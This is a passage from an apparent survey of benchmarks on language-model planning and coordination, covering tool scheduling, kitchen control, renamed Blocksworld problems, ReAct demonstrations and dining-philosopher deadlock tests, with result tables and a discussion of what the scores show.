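*PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) tests a model's ability to identify dependencies between steps separately from its ability to schedule them. The steps are calls to software tools, such as a database search or an image-processing program, and they share resources such as memory and processor time. No team of agents is involved, but the scheduling problem has the same form. In the first part, which covers 300 workflows, the model reads a request and works out which steps in the workflow depend on each other. In the second part, it receives the correct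 dependencies and only decides when each step should start.

The score for dependencies combines the share of the model's links that are correct with the share of correct links that the model found. A perfect score is 1. For each period of overload, the researchers multiply the excess demand, as a fraction of capacity, by how long it lasts, and then add up the results. If programs need 150 percent of the available memory for 2 seconds, that adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the total.

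At first, the models had to schedule the steps without knowing how much memory or processor time each step needed. Chen and colleagues then added this information to the prompt.

| Model | Dependency score | Overload without resource information | Overload with resource information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 3.70 | 3.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 4.03 | 2.94 |
| GLM-5 | 0.77 | 4.62 | 3.16 |
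| OpenAI o3 | 0.77 | 4.31 | 3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 3.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.73 | 3.46 | 3.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.69 | 4.43 | 4.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 4.59 | 4.17 |

Three simple schedulers provide a comparison for these numbers. Starting every step as soon as its dependencies allow takes 8.6 seconds on average and causes an overload of 5.87. Running the steps one at a time takes 15.2 seconds and still causes an overload of 2.93, because some steps are too big for the smaller machines even on their own. Running steps in parallel can't reduce this overload, so 2.93 is the minimum. The best simple rule, which delays a step until there is room for it, achieves this minimum and takes 9.1 seconds.

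DeepSeek V4 Pro with resource information also took 9.1 seconds, and its overload was 2.94. It had removed 99 percent of the avoidable overload in its earlier schedules. The strongest model in this comparison therefore matched the best rule, as in DynaSchedBench, but needed a language model's computing time. Its one advantage was that its schedules without overload used the machines somewhat more fully.

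Chen and colleagues conclude that skill with dependencies doesn't imply skill with resources. That holds for the schedules made without resource information, as expected, since a model can't share out memory without knowing where it is needed. The models reduced overload in those schedules mainly by spacing out the steps, which took 11 to 13 seconds. When the prompt includes the information, the two skills are closely linked, and the five models with the best dependency scores also have the lowest overload. The rank correlation between the two columns, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order, rises from 0.36 to 0.93. Eight models are a small sample, and Chen and colleagues found only a weak link when they looked at individual workflows. But the results fit the idea that one general ability helps with both kinds of problem, provided that the prompt contains the necessary information.

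### Newer models against a script

*DuoCook*, from October 2026, is the most recent of these tests and the hardest to interpret. One model controls two cooks in a three-dimensional kitchen and has to find the pots, boards and plates in a picture taken from above. The model chooses each cook's next action in a separate call, with a note on what the other cook is doing. Some of the 20 kitchens force the cooks to share equipment, some have moving counters, and three put the cooks in separate areas, so they have to pass items across a counter. Each game has four orders.

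The baseline is a script that follows a fixed list of priorities. A cook holding something tries first to deliver it, then to wash it, then to put it on a plate, and so on. The script reads the true location of everything from the game, so it doesn't have to interpret the picture.

| Controller | Orders completed (of 80) | Share | Kitchens with a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 35.0% | 18 |
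| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 | 28.8% | 16 |
| **Script** | **17** | **21.3%** | **14** |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 10 | 12.5% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 8.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 6 | 7.5% | 6 |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the script in 13 kitchens, lower in 4 and the same in 3. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 percent of the time. The model got this result even though 15 percent of its commands named the wrong place or an impossible action, errors that the script didn't make.

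But the script is a weak baseline. Nobody was waiting for 7 of the 24 dishes it served. It also gives the lowest priority to passing items across a counter, which the three divided kitchens require. It completed 1 of the 12 orders there, while GPT-6 Astra completed 7, and this difference accounts for 6 of the model's overall lead of 11 orders. In the other 17 kitchens, the model completed 21 orders and the script completed 16. Giving the script better priorities might close the rest of the gap.

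A completion rate of 35 percent looks poor for a model of late 2026, but it is impossible to tell how poor because *DuoCook* gives neither an optimum nor a human score. No controller completed all four orders in any game, and the last order arrives when only a quarter of the time is left. All models ran at a low reasoning setting and played each kitchen once per condition. The completion rate also doesn't separate mistakes in reading the picture from mistakes in planning. Claude Opus 5 gave valid commands more often than Qwen3.8 27B (71 percent against 55 percent) but completed fewer orders.

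*DuoCook* tests how much the prompt contributes. The full prompt has about 3,600 words, including descriptions of the workstations, advice on strategy and information about the other cook. A short version of about 440 words keeps little beyond the recipes, the scoring rule and the names of the actions. With the short prompt, GPT-6 Astra fell from 31 completed orders to 21 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 10 to 3, while the other three models hardly changed. (GPT-6 Astra's 31 is higher than its 28 in the table because this test left out the cooks' shared notebook, which didn't reliably help any model.) Neither drop is statistically significant over 20 kitchens. If GPT-6 Astra's drop is real, about a third of its completed orders depended on text that people had written about how to run the kitchen. Even with the short prompt, it completed more orders than the script.

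## Renamed planning problems: planning or familiar text

A language model can produce a good schedule without planning it, by recalling similar text, copying the structure of a demonstration or following a hint. Any of these methods can fail in a kitchen task where the usual order of steps is wrong.

Experimenters can remove demonstrations and hints, as Gong and colleagues partly did in MindAgent's ablations, but they can't remove what a finished model learned in training. This is a particular problem for cooking tasks, because recipes and guides to *Overcooked!* are common on the web. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) argue that common-sense tasks make it hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving what it has read. Their benchmark therefore includes problems reworded without changing their logic.

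### Recipes and executable plans

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) divides planning into knowing which actions exist and what they do, and choosing and ordering those actions so that none undoes the conditions another needs. Language models know a great deal about actions from their training text. Many reported successes with recipes or wedding plans test little beyond this knowledge, because human readers assume that a plausible plan works.

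Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, removed that benefit. They asked six models to write out the commands for 100 dishes, based on recipes from wikiHow and Instructables, and had a program check every step. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 error-free plans, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4 and 11 for Claude Opus 4.6. Typical errors were picking something up with full hands and cutting vegetables on a board that had just held raw chicken. Lu and colleagues trace some errors to the recipes themselves, which rarely mention steps such as washing an egg before cracking it.

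The standard is strict because a dish involves about 27 actions on average and a single mistake spoils the plan. The models also did much better when they were prompted to predict the effects of each action and check for hazards before writing it. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote 54 flawless plans and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 52. Knowing the recipe clearly wasn't enough, but the models had part of the missing skill and used it when prompted.

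### One problem in two vocabularies

PlanBench's best-known problems come from Blocksworld, an exercise with blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. A block must be clear, with nothing on top of it, before the hand can take it or place another block on it.

In the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The facts get new names too. "Clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "is on" becomes "craves". Here is the same problem both ways:

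| | Ordinary names | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange. Red, orange and yellow are on the table. Red, blue and yellow are clear. The hand is empty. | b craves c. Planet a, c and d. Province a, b and d. Harmony. |
| Goal | Orange is on blue. | c craves b. |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
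| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

A reader who has never heard of Blocksworld can solve the right-hand version by working backwards from the goal. Only "overcome c from b" makes c crave b, and it requires pain c and province b. "Attack c" produces pain c, but it requires province c, which isn't a starting fact. "Feast b from c" produces province c but ends harmony, which "attack c" also requires. "Succumb b" restores both harmony and province b. The four steps can therefore go in only one order.

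A conventional planning program uses only these rules, so new names don't affect it. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on any particular subject. PlanBench also has a version in which every name is a random string of letters and digits.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

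In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 block-stacking problems, each with three to five blocks. Without a worked example, it solved 210 problems with ordinary names, one when the names were replaced with unrelated words, and none when they were replaced with random strings. With a worked example, it solved 26 of the problems that used unrelated words, and 54 when the example also tracked the state after every action.

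Feedback also helped far more when the words were familiar. The researchers took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each version and gave it up to 15 more attempts, with a program pointing out its errors. GPT-4 solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only 5 of the renamed ones. This matters for MindAgent because GPT-4 relied heavily on error messages there, and those messages were written in kitchen terms.

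*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the test with newer models, including o1-mini and o1-preview, two early reasoning models that OpenAI had trained to write out long reasoning before answering. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved without a demonstration in the prompt.

| Model | Ordinary names | Unrelated words | Random strings |
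|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Before o1, progress on the ordinary problems had hardly carried over to the renamed ones. Explaining each strange word in the prompt and suggesting that the model translate the problem didn't help much. GPT-4 still solved only 10 percent of the renamed problems, compared with 35 percent of those in ordinary words. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives more direct evidence of recall. A language model used as a planner solved none of the renamed problems and tended to reply with actions from the original Blocksworld.

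o1-preview was an exception to this pattern, though the number of problems it solved still fell by almost half when unrelated words replaced the original names. The further drop with random strings is harder to interpret because the researchers also changed the prompt format.

Larger problems were a bigger obstacle. On 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6 percent. Longer plans offer more chances for a mistake, but this can explain only part of the decline. The small problems needed between 2 and 16 steps. Even if all of them had needed only 2 steps and all the large ones 40, a constant error rate per step would have given a success rate of 64 percent on the large problems. The model must have made more errors per step on the larger problems.

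It also had trouble recognizing problems that had no solution. Of 100 such problems in ordinary words, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to scheduling and again found large improvements over earlier models, but these required a lot of computing, and the answers were not guaranteed to be correct.

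### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest large comparison, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), uses much harder tasks, with 45 new ones in each of eight planning domains. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, whereas PlanBench's standard ones have at most five. In another domain, Childsnack, the planner must make and serve sandwiches for up to 284 children, some with allergies. The researchers also made a second version of every task, in which they replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

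| Planner | All 360 tasks, ordinary names | All 360 tasks, random strings | Childsnack (of 45), ordinary names | Childsnack (of 45), random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 44 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 41 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 38 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 41 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 33 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional program) | 234 | 234 | 23 | 23 |

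On tasks with no meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94 percent of its score and came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 planning competition. The two demonstrations in the prompt came from other domains, so the model couldn't copy a plan from them and change the names. It wrote more reasoning on the renamed tasks than on the originals.

Random strings don't fully disguise a problem. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It never identified the other four, which include Childsnack. When random strings replaced ordinary names, the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If the score had depended mainly on recognition, one would expect a much larger drop in the unrecognized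 domains. Results for a single domain are noisy because each model had one attempt per task. In one domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more tasks with random strings than with ordinary names.

The choice of new words can matter more than the renaming itself. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 four-block Blocksworld problems in 15 vocabularies. It solved 96 percent with ordinary names and between 5 and 47 percent with the others. It did worst when the new words suggested a different coherent subject, such as gardening or a court case, and better when the words were unrelated. When the new words were random strings, the model recognized Blocksworld and translated the problem back, and its reasoning took about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that its training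 data included a similar version.

In an October 2026 experiment, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older non-reasoning model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the names replaced (*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*). The model solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of them, respectively. The decline is milder than in PlanBench, but the problems were probably easier. In the pool they came from, the median shortest plan had four steps, and about one problem in eight had a goal that was already true at the start.

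### Long plans and familiar methods

A model can handle new and very large problems by carrying out a method it has already learned. In Blocksworld, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often did this. The method gives a valid plan for any number of blocks, though often not the shortest. Carrying it out correctly for hundreds of steps is difficult, but doing so doesn't show that the model could find a method for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

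Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans were also as short as possible. Their main problems asked for a tower made of "goal blocks", each of which started in a different tower. If d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and there are g goal blocks, the shortest plan has

2 Σ d(b) + 2(g − 1)

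steps. The planner moves each block that is in the way to the table, which takes two steps, and then needs two more for every goal block except the one at the bottom. A fixed procedure therefore gives the optimum without any search.

Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. The researchers also described the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. In this version, the model began to fail occasionally at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. So up to a certain size, it could still solve the problems after a rewording that changed much more than the names.

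The paper's overall figures are less impressive than its emphasis on the optimality of successful plans suggests. When the number of goal blocks varied, Gemini solved about 58 percent of the problems and only 21 percent optimally. Putting two goal blocks in each starting tower, so that they could get in each other's way, left the success rate about the same but reduced the optimal share to 10 percent. The model seems to have used a method that works best when the parts of a problem don't interact, but tasks in a shared kitchen nearly always do.

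### Demonstrations that resemble the task

Renaming tests the influence of training text, whereas Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested that of demonstrations. ReAct is a prompting method in which the model alternates between written thoughts and actions. The prompt normally includes two demonstrations of the same type of task the model has to do.

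The researchers used AlfWorld, a text-based household game with six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere, heating it or cleaning it. They replaced one or both demonstrations with demonstrations of a different task type. In another test, they kept the task type but used synonyms for objects and places, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

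| Model | Both demonstrations of the same type | One of a different type | Both of a different type | Same type, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 50.0 |

Given two demonstrations of a different type, every model failed almost completely. The GPT-4 tested here was the June 2023 version, which also scheduled the agents in MindAgent's kitchen. Synonyms had a much less consistent effect, ruining GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance but making little difference to GPT-3.5 Instruct's.

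The researchers conclude that the models retrieve and imitate the demonstration instead of reasoning. Part of the drop may instead occur because ReAct demonstrations also teach the commands, such as how to heat an egg. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52 to 9 percent when it had to put away two objects after seeing how to put away one, a task that needs no new command.

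The study has weaker evidence for its claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task raised GPT-4's score from 23.3 to 36.6 percent but lowered Claude 3 Opus's from 56.6 to 30 percent.

In MindAgent, by contrast, GPT-4 did almost as well with two steps of a demonstration as with a complete one. MindAgent's prompt also explained every command, recipe and tool, so this result is compatible with the AlfWorld one. It suggests that a demonstration matters most when it is the only source of this information. All four models in the AlfWorld study are now old, and newer models planned well in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues even though the demonstrations came from other domains.

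### What a drop after renaming means

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues took GPT-4's collapse on the renamed problems as strong evidence of pattern matching, arguing that reasoning should be robust to a change of names. Whether this is convincing depends mainly on how robust one thinks reasoning has to be. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but people would probably do worse too if they had to remember that "feast" means lifting one object off another. How much worse is unclear, because the researchers tested people only on problems with ordinary names. Of the 50 people given one Blocksworld problem each, 39 found a valid plan.

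GPT-4 went from 210 solved problems to one when the problems were renamed, and a glossary helped it very little. Human difficulty with renamed problems could excuse a moderate drop, but it is a poor excuse for these results. A person with the glossary could translate the problem and then solve it as usual.

A partial drop is different, because a model can't get far on these problems by luck. A program that chooses at random among the legal moves in the four-block problem above reaches the goal in four steps about 2.4 percent of the time, and longer problems are much harder to solve this way. When o1-preview solved 37 percent of the problems in which random strings replaced the names, it was doing something that worked without familiar names, although familiar names still helped it, as they help people.

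Kharlapenko and colleagues found traces of this inside QwQ-32B. They recorded the model's internal activity whenever it wrote the name of an action. Over about the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the patterns for the same action in different vocabularies became more alike. The researchers then inserted patterns from late in successful solutions into the early reasoning on other problems, which raised accuracy from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent. So the model builds a representation of what an action does, whatever its name, and this representation helps it solve the problem. This is closer to the evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for than any success rate.

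Critics have also changed their position. Valmeekam and colleagues described earlier models as approximate retrievers but o1 as an approximate reasoner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results now make familiar wording a poor general explanation for the strongest models' success at planning. It is still a serious explanation for GPT-4's performance in 2023, when MindAgent reported emergent planning in a kitchen task described in familiar words.

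### Criteria for a kitchen scheduler

These experiments suggest three working criteria for planning. The model should still succeed when the problem is renamed or reworded, it should succeed on larger problems, and it should adjust the schedule correctly when durations or tools change. A model that meets all three is unlikely to be relying on a remembered recipe, a copied demonstration or a hint that happens to fit.

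An experimenter could rename the soup-and-salad kitchen by calling the soup a lantern, the salad a ledger and the chopping board a harbour. Chopping becomes "forgiving" and boiling becomes "drifting", so a lantern needs 2 minutes of forgiving at a harbour and then 6 minutes of unattended drifting. The new words must replace the old ones everywhere, including in hints and error messages. Because QwQ-32B's results varied so much, the test should use several vocabularies. Another version should keep the kitchen words but state the rules in new sentences and a different order. The best schedule takes 8 minutes in every version. Experimenters should count impossible commands separately from poor schedules, since Debnath and colleagues found that malformed and impossible actions accounted for the whole decline in their test.

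To test the size criterion, the kitchen task could grow from two dishes to four, eight and sixteen while the demonstration still shows two. The share of perfect runs falls as schedules need more steps, even if the model plans just as well, so a better measure is how much longer its valid schedules take than the optimal schedule or those from a good dispatching rule.

Changing the durations can reverse the right order. Suppose that the soup now boils for only 1 minute, and the salad needs 6 minutes of unattended chilling instead of 2 minutes of tossing. One cook has the following options:

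| Order of work | Soup ready | Salad ready | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop for soup, then for salad | 3 min | 12 min | 12 min |
| Chop for salad, then for soup | 7 min | 10 min | 10 min |

A model that starts the soup first because that order is familiar now takes 2 minutes longer than necessary. The prompt mustn't contain advice such as "start the soup first", or the test will measure whether the model can ignore a bad hint. It also mustn't contain a hint to start with the longest unattended step, because that gives the answer away.

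If the experimenters change the tools, they need to record when each dish is ready as well as the makespan. With the original recipes and two cooks, a second chopping board leaves the makespan at 8 minutes but lets the salad be ready after 6 minutes instead of 8. A model that still makes the cooks take turns at one board would look optimal by makespan alone. The experimenters could also remove a board in the middle of a game. PlanBench similarly tests whether a model can revise a plan after an unexpected change.

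None of the kitchen experiments in MindAgent, ParaCook, DuoCook or SIMMER applies all three criteria. ParaCook varies the number of dishes. Its abstract step lists remove the kitchen setting, but they also remove the walking, so they don't isolate the effect of the words. Childsnack comes closest, with random names and hundreds of children to feed. But its actions have no durations and any valid plan counts as a success, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 40 out of 45 doesn't show whether the model can choose which dish to start first.

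## Dining philosophers: the same model with different prompts

When agents share equipment, a wrong guess about what the others will do can stop the whole team. In a deadlock, every agent waits for a resource that another holds, so none can proceed. Computer scientists have long studied deadlocks with a puzzle about philosophers who share forks. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns this puzzle into a test for language models. Adding a few sentences to the prompt reduced one model's deadlocks from nine games in ten to almost none.

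### Dijkstra's puzzle

According to Lamport's *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms* (2021), Edsger Dijkstra invented the puzzle for an examination in 1965, and Tony Hoare later named it. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. They alternate between thinking and eating spaghetti. Eating takes two forks, and each philosopher can reach only the nearest two. The philosophers stand for computer programs, and the forks stand for things that only one program can use at a time, such as a printer.

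Suppose all five philosophers get hungry at once and each picks up the fork on their right. No fork is left on the table, and everyone waits for a neighbour who is also waiting. Two cooks can get stuck the same way if one takes the only knife, the other takes the only cutting board, and neither lets go.

Dijkstra's own solution uses a shared lock, so that only one philosopher at a time can check whether the neighbours are eating and start to eat. Another solution is to number the forks and have everyone take the lower-numbered one first. One philosopher then reaches in the opposite direction from the rest, so they can't all end up waiting for each other in a circle.

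Both solutions need something that tells the philosophers apart or a lock that all of them share. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that without either, no deterministic program can guarantee that anyone eats. Their philosophers are identical, start in the same state, and have no central control or direct messages. If they take turns, one small action each, then all five are in the same state at the end of every round. Neighbours can't eat at the same time, so nobody ever eats.

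Lehmann and Rabin's method uses random choices to break the symmetry. A hungry philosopher picks a side at random, waits for that fork and takes it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first fork back and picks a side at random again. With probability 1, somebody eventually eats, although a particular philosopher may starve.

Copies of a language model aren't deterministic, because each samples its tokens at random. This randomness helps prevent deadlock only if the model assigns substantial probability to different actions. If five copies word their explanations differently but all reach for the right fork, they can deadlock just as identical deterministic machines can.

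### How DPBench works

In DPBench, each philosopher is a separate copy of the same model. A game lasts up to 30 time steps. At each step, a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release any forks or wait. The philosophers are always hungry, and the forks return to the table automatically after a meal. Each philosopher knows which forks it holds and whether the two nearest ones are free, but can't see the rest of the table.

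Hasan and BusiReddyGari varied the timing, the messages, the prompt and the number of philosophers. In simultaneous games, everyone chooses before anyone moves, and if two philosophers try to grab the same fork, the lower-numbered one gets it. In sequential games, they act in turn and see what has changed. The default prompt includes the puzzle's name and instructions to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly.

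The game ends as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork. DPBench counts this as a deadlock on the assumption that nobody will let go, although any of them could do so at the next step. The deadlock rate therefore measures how often a team gets into the jam, not whether it could have got out. Even Lehmann and Rabin's method would sometimes fail this test. All five philosophers draw the same side on the first move with probability

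2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16,

so about 6 percent of games would end at once.

### Five philosophers acting at once

The first version of DPBench, from February 2026, covered three models. A revised version added Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and a baseline that acts at random. The table shows the results for five philosophers with the default prompt and no messages.

| Controller | Games per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous | Meals per time step, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
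|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 0.455 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 0.437 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0.146 | 0% |
| **Random action** | 30 | **13.3%** | **0.303** | **0%** |

In simultaneous games, every model deadlocked more often than random action did. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 games and random action in 4 of 30, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences for the other four models are too large to be due to chance.

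In the transcript of a game with three copies of GPT-5.2, each philosopher noted that both forks were free, decided that a consistent order would help, and took the fork on the right. This caused a deadlock, because no fork was left for anyone to pick up second. Hasan and BusiReddyGari call this convergent reasoning. The textbook solution also uses a consistent order, but it ranks the forks themselves, so the philosophers don't all start with the fork on the same side. Random agents deadlock less often because they rarely all do the same thing.

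In sequential games, where turn-taking should make the task easier, three of the models had no deadlocks. Random agents had none either, so avoiding deadlock in these games is not evidence of skill. Random agents also ate only about a sixth as many meals per time step as in simultaneous games, which suggests that only one philosopher acts in each step. If so, each philosopher has about six moves per game instead of 30, which leaves fewer chances for a deadlock.

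Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked about as often in sequential games as in simultaneous ones. A philosopher can see that one of its forks is gone but not that everyone else is already holding one, so the last to act may take the remaining fork and complete the deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suspect that Claude and Grok were too inclined to wait. Waiting helps to cause a deadlock when a philosopher is already holding a fork, although it prevents one when the philosopher has none.

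The ranking changes when it is based on meals per time step. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 served about one and a half times as many as random action. By this measure, they coordinated better than chance, even though two deadlocked far more often.

However, meals per time step can overstate the performance of a team that deadlocks. DPBench divides the meals in each game by the number of time steps, and a deadlock ends the game. If the step count also stops at the deadlock, a team that eats two meals in four steps and then deadlocks scores 0.5, while one that eats nine meals in 30 steps scores 0.3. GPT-5.2's lead over random action is probably real, since three quarters of its games ran to the end. Grok's lead is less certain, because 14 of its 20 games stopped early.

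### A high reward with no meals

Combining several goals in one score can hide the difference between avoiding deadlock and getting anything done. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, show this with a separate version of the game from June 2026. The philosophers act one at a time, in a new random order each round, and have five turns each. The reward for a game is

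r = D + 0.5T − 0.3V − 0.1W.

D is 1 if the game ends without a deadlock and 0 otherwise. T is the number of meals divided by the total number of turns, V is the variance of the philosophers' meal counts, and W is the share of actions spent waiting.

With five philosophers, Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827, although nobody ate in any of its 30 games. It avoided deadlock in 25 of them, which added 0.833 to the average, and waiting penalties subtracted 0.006. Since nobody ate, there was no inequality to penalize.

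The formula can even make eating a disadvantage. A meal takes at least three turns, two to pick up the forks and one to eat, so nobody can eat twice in five turns. Without deadlock or waiting, the reward depends only on how many of the five philosophers eat.

| Philosophers who eat | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 0.968 |
| 3 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 1.032 |
| 5 | 1.100 |

The first meal adds 0.02 to the reward but also subtracts 0.048 because the other four philosophers have not eaten. Only a team that feeds at least four philosophers earns a higher reward than one that feeds none. Claude Opus 4.7 served the most meals in the study, about 2.6 per game. These meals added 0.05 to its average reward, but their unequal distribution subtracted 0.06.

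DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B received a reward of 1.0 in every setting because its philosophers never did anything. The program that read the model's answers couldn't find a single usable command in them. This was a fault in how the model and the game were connected, so the rewards don't measure the model's ability to coordinate.

The study also gives deadlock rates for newer models with five philosophers: 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates can't be compared directly with DPBench's, because the philosophers acted one at a time and had fewer turns. The study has no random baseline, so it is unclear whether 10 percent is good.

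### Changing only the prompt

For DPBench, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried four other prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran 20 games with each. In every game, five philosophers acted simultaneously without exchanging messages.

| Prompt | Deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: rules and actions only | 100% | 0 |
| Default: also goals and a warning about deadlock | 90% | 0.146 |
| Think about what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 |
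| Sometimes wait before grabbing | 0% | 0.275 |
| Fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.733 |

With the minimal prompt, every game ended before anyone had eaten. DPBench gives these games a perfect fairness score because all the philosophers had the same number of meals, none. Telling the philosophers to avoid deadlock had little measurable effect, since the gap between deadlock rates of 100 and 90 percent could be chance, but explaining how to avoid it had a very large effect.

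The prompt about delays advises the philosophers to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork, but to act if they have been waiting long. This prevented every deadlock, but the team served no more meals than random agents did. Much of the improvement must have come from the philosophers acting less often.

In the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. Neighbours such as 0 and 1 then start with the same fork, and the one who doesn't get it has to wait without a fork. All five can therefore never hold one fork each.

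If every philosopher obeys this rule, the game is deterministic, and all 30 steps can be worked out by hand. The philosophers eat 22 meals in total. Philosopher 2 eats ten times, philosophers 0 and 4 eat six times each, and philosophers 1 and 3 never eat, because they lose every tie to a neighbour with a lower number. The reported averages match this exactly, with 0.733 meals per step (22/30), a fairness score of 0.409 and no variation between games. Gemini evidently followed the rule without exception, and two philosophers starved in every game. The fixed-order prompt didn't mention fairness.

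### Messages and group size

In games with a single round of messages, a philosopher sends a note to its neighbours along with its action, and they read it before their next move. The messages had almost no effect on Gemini's deadlock rate, which was 86.7 percent with them and 90 percent without. GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25 percent without messages to 65 percent with them. By the time a neighbour reads "I will take my left fork", the sender has already taken it. GPT-5.2 also did what it had announced only 29 percent of the time.

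With three rounds of messages before each action, none of Gemini's 20 games ended in deadlock, and with five rounds, one did. The team served 0.557 meals per step with three rounds and 0.532 with five, both well above the rate for random action.

These games changed more than the number of rounds. The philosophers talked before they acted, and were prompted to state their own plan and what they would like their neighbours to do. Nobody tested a single round of discussion before the action, so it isn't clear that three rounds are necessary. Memory, by contrast, made no detectable difference. Gemini still deadlocked in 85 percent of games when the philosophers could see the last three time steps, and in 90 percent when they could see the last five.

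Gemini's deadlock rate also dropped to 10 percent when the table had ten philosophers instead of five, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 76.7 to 16.7 percent. But the rate for random action fell too, from 13.3 percent to 0, so these drops don't by themselves show that coordination gets easier in a larger group.

Part of the reason is that a deadlock requires every philosopher to be holding one fork. Suppose that all the forks are free and each of N philosophers reaches right with probability p and otherwise left. If they don't all reach the same way, two of them go for the same fork and one gets nothing. The probability of an immediate deadlock is therefore

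p^N + (1 − p)^N.

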